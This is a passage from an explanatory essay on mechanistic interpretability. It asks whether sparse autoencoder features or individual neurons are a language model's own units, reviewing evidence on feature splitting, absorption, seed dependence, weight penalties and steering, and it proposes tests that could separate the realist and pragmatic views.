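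The training loss doesn't identify a correct dictionary size either. Over the range that Templeton and colleagues tested, the loss kept falling as they used more compute, and the best number of features kept rising. A realist can reply that Claude has eleven San Francisco concepts, and that the smallest dictionary had too few features to separate them.

Dictionary size also determines which steering handles are available. The 1-million-feature dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel as well as the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature used for steering comes from the 34-million-feature dictionary. Either direction might be useful, depending on how specific the steering should be. Someone who wants to suppress the concept of San Francisco with the largest dictionary has to suppress at least eleven features.

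Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They used two methods:

- **Stitching** moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them can replace similar features that the smaller SAE already has. Others improve its reconstructions when added, so they carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked.
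- **A meta-SAE** is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. It often rebuilt a direction from a few more general ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

Small dictionaries are incomplete, and large ones contain features that can be divided further. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task or look for units in some other way.

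The stitching result is stronger evidence than the Einstein result that dictionary features aren't the model's own units. The Einstein feature's direction overlaps with more general ones, but a model could store Einstein near other scientists and still use that direction as a single unit. Peng and colleagues found about 70% recurrence across dictionary sizes, which suggests that splitting doesn't affect every feature, although they studied embedding models.

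### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that when a feature splits, the general feature often doesn't keep working alongside the specific ones, which makes splitting more harmful. They studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S but was inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction also carried the first-letter information. This is called feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs.

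The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose a model stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1). The word "short" then gives x = (1, 1), while other words starting with S give (1, 0). Two dictionaries rebuild both vectors perfectly:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
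| Activations on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Dictionary B has the lower penalty whether we penalize the sum of the activations or the number of active features. An ordinary encoder can also compute dictionary B's activations. With the encoder row (1, −1) and no bias, the S feature's activation is 0 on "short" and 1 on other S words.

Dictionary B does better because "short" never occurs without its first letter. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that a dictionary is penalised for merging concepts, but it assumes that the concepts occur in varied combinations. That assumption fails when a specific concept always implies a general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity wasn't enough to remove it.

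Absorption affects steering and suppression differently. Adding (1, 0) promotes words starting with S equally under both dictionaries, because the model receives the same vector. But clamping dictionary B's S feature to zero on "short" does nothing, because the feature is already inactive there, so the first-letter information stays in the vector. Steering with B's "short" feature also promotes words starting with S in general.

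A label based on the most strongly activating texts won't reveal any of this, because those texts don't include the missing cases. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the relevant concept was present when a feature was active, and got good results for strong activations. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, and absorption would show up in that measurement.

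### Different random seeds

Because of permutation symmetry, two training runs can number the same features differently, but this doesn't explain why they would learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, about 30% of features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did, even at the same sparsity.

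The share of features that two SAEs have in common depends heavily on the matching rule. In Jedryszek and Crook's example, which uses SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, about 48% of features had a match when the rule only required a decoder direction in the other SAE with a cosine above 0.7. Only 1.7% of the same features matched under a stricter rule, which required the encoder and decoder cosines to both exceed 0.7 and the best one-to-one pairings by encoder and by decoder to agree.

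Low recurrence doesn't by itself refute the realist view. Suppose a model has 437,000 equally learnable concepts, and each SAE learns a random 131,000 of them. Two SAEs would then share 30% of their features, even though every feature in both was real. Adding one SAE's unshared features to the other should supply new information, as in the stitching experiments. If the SAEs had instead divided the same information differently, the added features would be mostly redundant.

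Paulo and Belrose favour the pragmatic view. They describe an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activation space, and don't consider them a complete or universal list of what the model uses.

### A weight penalty that raises recurrence and steering success

Jedryszek and Crook tried to make features more reproducible by adding a penalty on the SAE's weights. The new term in the loss is

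λ_w (‖Wₑ‖² + ‖W_d‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They kept every decoder direction at norm 1, so the second part was constant and the penalty in practice acted only on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three random seeds, and tested steering at 40 active features per token. The earlier figure of 6.3% for randomly chosen features came from the version without the penalty.

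| | No weight penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live features shared between seeds, strict rule | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Average cosine with the best match in another seed | At most 0.32 | About 0.7 |
| Sampled features with a valid label | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The dictionary with more reproducible features also steered better, but this supports the realist view less than it first appears to. The penalty removed about 90% of the features, which accounts for much of the rise in the share that recurred. If the original share was close to 2%, the number of shared features rose from about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest.

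The steering gain has a similar problem. Jedryszek and Crook steered only with features that had a valid label, and 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0%, not far above 6.3%. That would be too harsh, since a feature without a valid label might still steer well, but it shows how much the result depends on which features are included.

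Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty helps by removing redundant directions that would otherwise interfere with steering. This explanation doesn't fit additive steering well, because the model receives x + αdᵢ, so the other features in the dictionary can't affect the result. It seems more likely that the average rose because the pool contained fewer weak features, or because the remaining directions were better. They also suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but left that comparison for later work.

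The penalty also raised the rank correlation between how well a feature's label predicted its activations and how often steering with that feature succeeded, from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still weak.

Jedryszek and Crook point to another method that leaves a small core of features. Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE, kept the features that contributed most to the model's next-token predictions, and repeated the process. Only 197 of about 65,000 features persisted through the cycles. Some of that persistence is due to the method itself, because each cycle starts with the selected encoder rows and holds them fixed. Still, features selected for their contribution to the model's predictions are better candidates for the model's own units than features selected only for reconstruction.

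### The case for neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix too many unrelated concepts to study, but some researchers now dispute that they do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for this mixing was misread. One famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

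For language models, the essay gives preliminary estimates from audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the estimates are for "poles", the two ends of a neuron's range:

- Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations to include and on what counts as one thing. An "offshoot" can be quite distant. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

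A more detailed account of the method came in November, for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, made three kinds of test:

1. **Removing weak activations.** They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each run. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.
2. **Tracing causes and effects.** For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
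3. **Testing descriptions.** AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. From the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

These tests are stronger than reading a neuron's top examples, because the second examines how the model uses the neuron. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text will rarely resemble what a neuron detects. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

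IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The definition makes a large difference. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, in a random sample of 500. Since the model is the same, the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard.

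Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture, since neurons act in combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

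Work outside Goodfire supports part of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

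"At once" makes this a weaker claim than one meaning per neuron. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has one function if judged by its output, but at least two if judged by the texts that activate it.

Neurons have one advantage over SAE features as candidates for the model's own units. The model computes them whether or not anyone trains a dictionary, and each neuron's output is its activation times one fixed vector. Unlike a rotation of the residual stream, mixing the neurons generally changes the model's behaviour, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Although neurons are undisputed parts of the model, researchers disagree about whether each one has a meaning simple enough to use.

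Since each neuron writes a fixed vector, researchers can steer with that vector as they would with a decoder direction. In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons selected by their inputs and outputs steered about as well as trained methods. If that holds up, steering may not need an SAE. Researchers also couldn't use steering success to identify the model's own units, because directions from different sources would work about equally well.

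### What would separate the two views

One argument for the pragmatic view is that the model's response to x + αdᵢ doesn't depend on where dᵢ came from. Two dictionaries can divide the same activation vectors differently and both supply directions that work for steering, as A and B do in the absorption example. A researcher who has tested a direction across strengths and tasks can use it without knowing whether it is one of the model's own units. But the tests apply only to that direction. Without some reason to think the feature is a unit, they don't justify assuming that clamping it to zero removes the concept, or that a similar feature elsewhere will behave the same way.

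Interpretable features alone don't show that an SAE has found the model's own units. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well on the usual automatic measures as SAEs trained on trained models, possibly because the text has a sparse structure that random weights preserve. Evidence that the features are the model's own units has to go beyond what this random-weight baseline produces.

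A fairly easy test would be to train several SAEs with different seeds, split one dictionary's features into those that recur in the others and those that don't, and steer with both groups at equal strength. If the recurring features steered better, recurrence would have some practical use. The two groups would need to be active about equally often, because common concepts are easier to learn in every run and may also be easier to steer towards.

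A more direct test would compare dictionaries that fit equally well but divide the vectors differently. In the absorption example, A treats the first letter of "short" as a separate part, and B doesn't. Removing (1, 0) from the vector for "short" leaves (0, 1). If the model can still use the word correctly but can no longer name its first letter, A's division matches the model's own better. If the model loses both abilities together, B's division matches better. On the realist view, the same dictionary should keep matching better across many texts and tasks, whereas on the pragmatic view, which dictionary matches better should change with the task.

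Ma and colleagues found that the effects of SAE features add up better than those of randomly rotated directions. A pragmatist can accept this result, because it shows only that some ways of dividing activations into features are better than arbitrary ones, not that one good dictionary is better than another.

A further check could compare the neurons that respond to a direction in ordinary text with those that respond when steering adds it. When a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, certain neurons in later layers respond to the bridge direction. If the direction is a unit that the model uses, adding it to an unrelated text should activate many of the same neurons. If steering makes the model write about the bridge through a largely different set of neurons, the direction is a steering handle that works by a different mechanism from the one the model uses when a text mentions the bridge.
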